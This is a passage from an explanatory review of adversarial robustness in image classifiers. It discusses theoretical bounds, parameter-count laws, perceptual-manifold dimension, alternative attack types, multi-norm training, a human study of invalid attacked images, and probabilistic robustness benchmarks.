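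On CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues computed this lower bound on error for cats and horses. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound stayed at zero until the budget reached about 0.2, more than six times 8/255. This agrees with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between all ten classes. Under ℓ2 attacks, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a higher error than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training no longer converged with ℓ2 budgets above 1.5.

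A bound of zero on a few thousand images doesn't guarantee a bound of zero on all possible pictures of cats and horses, because a larger sample would contain closer pairs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses optimal transport to derive limits from the full distribution of each class, but nobody knows that distribution for photographs. The available measurements give no sign that overlap between classes matters at 8/255.

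### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

Geometry may also determine how large a robust network has to be. A model with about n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training labels, much as n unknowns can satisfy n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. Smoothness matters because an attacker who changes the input slightly cannot change a smooth function's output much.

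The law assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, so it has memorized part of the noise. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states it, the model's steepest slope is then at least a constant times

√(nd/p)

where p is the number of parameters. The reason, leaving out constants and logarithms, is a counting argument. On concentrated data, a function with slope at most L has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it rarely matches a noisy label by luck. The chance is roughly exp(−d/L²) for one label and exp(−nd/L²) for n of them. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

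For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-70-16, the network used for several RobustBench records, has 267 million parameters, which is enough by this count. WideResNet-28-10 has about a seventh as many, which is far too few. The law might therefore help explain why larger networks are more robust.

However, having enough parameters does not make a network robust. The law only implies that a smaller model must be steep. Above the threshold, it predicts the "potential existence" of a smooth fit, as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) puts it, and training may not find that fit. Even a smooth fit to the training images can misclassify new ones. The threshold is also uncertain, because the law does not specify its constants and assumes that the data are concentrated in all 3,072 dimensions, or are a mixture of parts that are. The 2022 paper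 drops this assumption and gets a weaker bound of √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

In experiments, robustness does not jump at 154 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues' network with 79 million parameters was slightly more robust than a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same amount of computation, mainly because it saw more images. If the law applied directly, adding images would make networks less robust. With 50 million synthetic images, nd is about 154 billion, nearly 600 times the number of parameters in WideResNet-70-16, yet synthetic images made networks more robust. These results are consistent with the law because it limits only models that memorize noise in their labels, and a network that sees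 each image once or twice has little chance to memorize that noise.

### Could robustness be too hard to compute?

A robust classifier might exist, and the training images might contain enough information to identify it, but finding it might take an impractical amount of computation. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn proposed this explanation in 2018. Bhagoji and colleagues summarize the result as showing that, for some classification tasks, no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn a robust classifier. In this model, the learner can request only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Gradient descent works roughly this way, because each update uses gradients averaged over a batch.

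The proof establishes that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that classifying CIFAR-10 is one of them. The slow gains from extra computation don't show that it is, because we would also see them if the task were easy and the current methods were inefficient.

### The inputs that a network accepts

The number of values in an image and the distribution of photographs are fixed, but Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters for robustness is a property of the network, and that training can reduce it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network gives that label with a probability above 90%. These inputs can be any 32-by-32 pictures, not only photographs, and most possible pictures look like static.

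To collect samples from this set, they do the following up to a million times for each class:

1. Draw an image of pure noise, with every value chosen evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises the logarithm of the class's probability.
3. Return any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 90%, then keep the image.

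They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

It is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the nearest is μ to the power −d. For μ = 1.1, this is 83% in two dimensions and 15% in twenty, so we can estimate d from the observed ratios. In high dimensions, the method needs an unrealistic number of samples and underestimates d, so the estimates for networks are lower bounds.

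| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |

Across 18 networks from RobustBench, both estimates fall as robust accuracy rises. The pattern also appears on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 has a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs of one class have a ratio of about 20. It also appears in CLIP, a model that was not trained on fixed classes and scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP gave about the same result for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

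The accepted images almost always look like noise. The exceptions are in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. People can recognize the horse, dog and deer samples from Peng, Xu and colleagues' network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy. The participation ratios for those classes are 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios range from 1,397 to 3,016 and all the samples look like noise. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the accepted images vary match those of photographs barely better than chance.

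### Why a high dimension could bring the set closer

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link to adversarial examples with a simplified model, in which the accepted set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space with D. Its centre is a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius, the root mean square of its principal radii.

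Each value of a random point has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6 in every direction. The ellipsoid doesn't extend in D − d directions, so the whole difference in those directions counts towards the distance, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

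For D = 3,072, d = 10 and a radius larger than 1.3, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. In simulations with principal radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives only about 11 here because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so ignores the short radii. In real networks, the squared distance from random noise to the accepted image also falls as the dimension rises, from about 600 for the lowest dimensions towards zero for the highest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise.

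The simplified model explains less than it seems to. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7, so an attacker starting from a typical point could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The model also predicts that reducing the dimension further in the best networks would help little. Going from 250 dimensions to 10 raises the predicted distance from 21.7 to 22.6, which is hardly enough to explain why the most robust networks still misclassify more than a quarter of attacked images when people misclassify far fewer.

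### Does the dimension cause the vulnerability?

Salvatore and colleagues call the high dimension the fundamental reason for adversarial examples and conclude that networks cannot become robust without reducing it. The correlation across 18 networks is weak support for this, because many of them share an architecture, a loss or a source of extra images and so are not independent tests. Adversarial training could also lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate effects. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. A better test would be to train a network to reject noise, without attacking any photographs, and see whether it becomes robust.

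The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often assign their answers a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones average 60–70% on the test images they classify correctly. Typical images therefore pass the threshold for an ordinary network, but only unusually clear ones pass for a robust network. This probably makes the robust network's set look smaller.

Strictly speaking, all of these sets have 3,072 dimensions, because if a network gives an image a probability above 90%, a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 90%. People also still recognize a dog in a picture with faint noise. The estimates for networks describe how widely the samples spread. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are only a small part of what people would recognize, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between people and machines.

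The way the samples are collected matters even more. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the 3,060 reported for the ordinary network. If the search started from photographs, the samples would stay close to photographs, and the same network's ratio would probably be near 10. The estimate for ordinary networks therefore mainly confirms that noise is never far from an image they classify confidently, as the distance measurements also found.

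The low estimates for robust networks are harder to explain by the starting point, because the search has to move a long way from the noise and ends in similar pictures from different starting points. Salvatore and colleagues could not complete the search for one class in each of two networks, one of them the leaderboard's top entry, and they had to add noise or momentum for some of the more robust networks. They also left out networks that mask their gradients, because sampling those would have taken much more computation.

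## Is a pixel limit of 8/255 the right test?

Most of the CIFAR-10 scores so far assume that the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. This limit approximates the set of all changes that leave a picture showing the same thing, which nobody can define exactly. It excludes some changes that people hardly notice, such as a small rotation, so the scores overstate how robust the networks are. It may also permit changes that make a horse unrecognizable, and counting those as failures would understate robustness.

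### A few large changes instead of many small ones

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their MNIST network, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the condition. They altered digits until these fooled three ordinary networks with the same architecture, then tried them on the robust one, so they did not even need its gradients. Their attack looks for an image x that minimizes

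c·f(x) + β·|x − x₀|₁ + (|x − x₀|₂)²

where x₀ is the original digit, f measures how far the attack is from success, and c and β are weights. The second term uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Penalizing this sum favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

Sharma and Chen's attack fooled the robust network on 94.5% of the digits. Its changes summed to 34 on average, as much as turning 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. PGD with a limit of 0.8 succeeded on 99.9%, but its changes summed to 270. PGD left visible noise even at a limit of 0.3, where it seldom worked. Sharma and Chen's side-by-side pictures show a gentler setting of their attack, which succeeded on 39.9%.

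Part of this weakness comes from the thresholds in the robust network's first layer. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 usually cannot cross them, but one who can turn a black pixel white can do so easily.

Raising the limit during training did not help. Sharma and Chen retrained the network against PGD with larger limits, and its accuracy under attack fell from 91.14% at 0.3 to 11.35% at 0.4, the score for labelling every digit "1". At limits of 0.5 or more, no classifier could do better, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square.

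### Rotations and shifts

Moving a picture by one pixel can change the values along an object's edge by 200 levels, so a limit of 8 levels rules out almost every rotation and shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis. The attacker chooses only the angle and the two shifts, so they could try 775 combinations on each image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

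| Training | Unaltered | One random combination | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| PGD with an ℓ∞ limit | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

PGD training gives almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Even a single combination of the two, chosen at random rather than by an attacker, lowers the network's accuracy by 22 points. Missing pixels are not the main cause, because the ordinary network did nearly as badly when Engstrom and colleagues enlarged the canvas to keep the whole picture in view.

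Adversarial training needs an attack that finds nearly the worst change, and PGD does not do this for rotations. On the PGD-trained network, 200 gradient steps left 33.24% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift left 19.38%. The loss has many low peaks across angles and shifts, and a gradient attack gets stuck on them. Within the pixel limit, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found peaks of nearly equal height. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random combinations, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

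An attacker may also use a change that the developers never considered. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced an ImageNet test that included four new types of attack, and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

### Training against several attacks at once

Developers could add every known type of attack to the training, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) show in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one type can conflict with robustness to another. They use Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, in which one strong feature usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many weak features are each shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

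An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η reverses the sign of every weak feature's average and barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can lower the sum of the weak features by only 2. For a positive input with 3,072 weak features and η at 0.054, that sum is about 166.

Suppose one attacker flips the strong feature of a positive input, and another reverses the weak features of a negative input. Both inputs now have a strong feature that is usually −1 and weak features that lean towards +1. They follow the same distribution, so whichever answer a classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than answering "positive" every time. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, because an attacker who moves the strong feature can hide it among the weak ones.

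Photographs may not behave this way, so they also trained wide CIFAR-10 networks. Their ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, half the usual one, and their ℓ1 budget was 2000/255, enough to move seven values across their whole range. For each training image, they ran both types of attack and kept the one with the higher loss. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images when the attacker can use the more damaging of two attack types.

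| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attack | ℓ∞ attack or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the types did not conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row is the score of a network trained and tested on only the harder type of attack. Networks trained against both types come within about 5 points of that score, so the conflict on CIFAR-10 is much milder than in the artificial problem. These networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images but fail on new images, as do networks trained against a single type of attack.

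An attacker can also combine the two types, for instance by using half the rotation and half the pixel budget. This combination lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Each type of attack that developers add to training also makes training take longer.

More recent methods have improved robustness to two norms together. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent, or MSD, which computes a step for each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang, Mo and colleagues train separate copies of a network, each on its own task, and keep a running average of their parameters. After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, they begin resetting all the copies to this average every five passes. The table shows their AutoAttack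 results for a wide network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, about 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ only | 87.32% | 46.11% | 53.97% |
| MSD | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% |
| *Generalist++*, copies for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 88.10% | 53.29% | 68.07% |
| *Generalist++*, a third copy for clean images | 89.66% | 50.62% | 63.44% |

Adding ℓ2 attacks to the training did not reduce ℓ∞ robustness. This doesn't contradict Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, which covers ℓ∞ paired with ℓ1, not ℓ2. Some of the gain may come from averaging the parameters, which often helps adversarial training on its own. The paper reports a "union" score of 60.68% for the two-copy version, but this is the average of the two robust accuracies. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks is at most the lower of the two, 53.29%.

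Robustness to two norms does not guarantee robustness to other changes. On a version of the test set with severe blur, altered brightness and similar distortions, the PGD-trained network was 74.83% accurate and the three-copy version 79.64%, but the MSD network was only 48.83% accurate.

### Attacked images that people misread

The top network on RobustBench misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize these images after the attack. Three members of their research group classified all 2,629, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same with the unaltered versions. They worked at home or in their offices over several days, in batches of 100. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

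On average, the three people correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 about 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same mistake as the network, apparently because the attack had produced a picture of something else. The other invalid images didn't clearly show anything.

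To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would recognize all 7,371 images that the network got right under attack. They added the average number that people recognized among the other 2,629 and got 90.46%, close to the ceiling their scaling laws predict.

They also rescored the network without the 727 invalid images. Its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). The estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network is still about 17 points behind. Invalid images account for at most 28% of its failures, and the other 1,902 are on images that still show their class by the study's own rule.

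### How reliable is the human study?

Three people are a small sample, and all three belonged to the group whose claim they were testing. They knew the ten classes but had no special training in telling them apart. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and have put some of the images online as a quiz so others can check the result.

The attack did not cause all of the human mistakes. It lowered the participants' average accuracy by 25%, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The network misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack, and some of these are probably hard for anyone. Such images perhaps account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points missing from the human estimate.

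The human estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody tested. If people misread 5% of them, the estimate would fall to about 86.8%. It would fall further if an attacker could target people. AutoAttack targeted the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how people would do under an attack designed to fool people.

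*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv et al., 2023) provides independent evidence. It found that small changes designed on robust networks could strongly alter which category people saw in a picture, while changes designed on ordinary networks could not. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the pictures were larger photographs from ImageNet, the changes were limited in ℓ2 norm, and people could fail to find the right category even with extra time. In an earlier study that used ordinary networks, the images misled people only when they had to answer quickly.

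This supports the claim that attacks on robust networks can produce invalid images, but it cannot confirm the figure of 727, because the images and limits were different. It also suggests that the standard test becomes less fair as networks improve. An ordinary network fails after changes that nobody can see, so few of its failures should involve invalid images. An attacker more often has to alter what people see to fool a robust network.

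### Networks that keep their answer too long

If an attack changes a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier should change its answer to "dog". Researchers call the mistake of still answering "cat" excessive invariance. RobustBench counts that answer as correct because it compares every answer with the original label. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that defending against ordinary adversarial examples, where the classifier wrongly changes its answer, can make excessive invariance more common.

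The conflict arises because one limit applies to every picture. Suppose a faint picture of a cat becomes a dog after a change of 5 levels, while a clear picture of a truck remains a truck until the change reaches 20. A network that keeps its answer for changes of up to 8 levels is wrong about the cat between 5 and 8, and it may also change its answer about the truck at 9. Lowering the limit to 5 would fix the mistake about the cat but leave more harmless changes to the truck untested. Raising it to 20 would test those changes but require the network to keep calling the first picture a cat long after it had become a dog.

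Adversarial training may teach networks excessive invariance by training them on wrong labels. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training also create invalid images. If an attacked image now shows another class but keeps its old label, the network learns to ignore a change that should alter its prediction. Dong and colleagues blame the same wrong labels for robust overfitting.

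The test rewards excessive invariance. On about 280 images, the top network and most of the people chose the same class, which the test counts as wrong. A network could score higher on these images only by disagreeing with the people, so a score of 100% would be a sign of excessive invariance if the three participants are representative. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also have changed class without the network changing its answer. The human study did not include those images, so it could not detect such cases.

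### Alternative tests

The most direct remedy is to have people check the attacked images and remove the invalid ones, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. This is slower and more expensive than an automatic test, and because AutoAttack produces different images for each network, people would have to repeat the check for every new network. The procedure also favors the network if people check only the images it got wrong, since removing failures can only raise its score.

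Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer an attack that never creates invalid images. The attacker would look for

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), where |δ|∞ ≤ ε and people still give x + δ the label y

They call for such an attack but have not built one. The second condition is the difficult one because no formula exists for it. Developers could use another network to check it, but an attacker might fool that network too, and a network that nobody could fool would already be the robust classifier they are looking for.

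Engstrom and colleagues would instead extend the test by combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts. This catches failures that the ℓ∞ limit misses, but the search requires more computation and the result is less certain because gradient attacks are unreliable for rotations. It also does not solve the problem of invalid images.

Another proposal replaces the attacker with chance. The probabilistic robustness of a network on an image x is

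PR(x, γ) = the probability that the network classifies x + δ correctly

where δ is a random change, for example one that moves each value independently by up to γ. Supporters argue that many applications only need failures to be rare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 networks by this measure. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A γ of 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255, and 0.12 is about 31/255.

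| Training | Clean | Random changes, γ = 0.03 | Random changes, γ = 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 48.99% |

At the smaller noise level, the ordinary network looks almost perfect, even though an attacker can fool it on every image. Probabilistic robustness therefore does not measure whether someone who looks for a failure can find one, which is the question adversarial examples first raised. It may be the right measure for a camera with a noisy sensor, but not for a system that someone wants to deceive.

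The two columns for random changes also leave out images that the network misclassifies without noise. If we count those as failures, the ordinary network is right about 92.6% of the time at the smaller noise level and the PGD-trained one about 83.5%. At the larger level, the ordinary network is right about 45% of the time and the PGD-trained one about 80%. Adversarial training therefore protects against heavy random noise, even though it wasn't designed to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that train only for probabilistic robustness.
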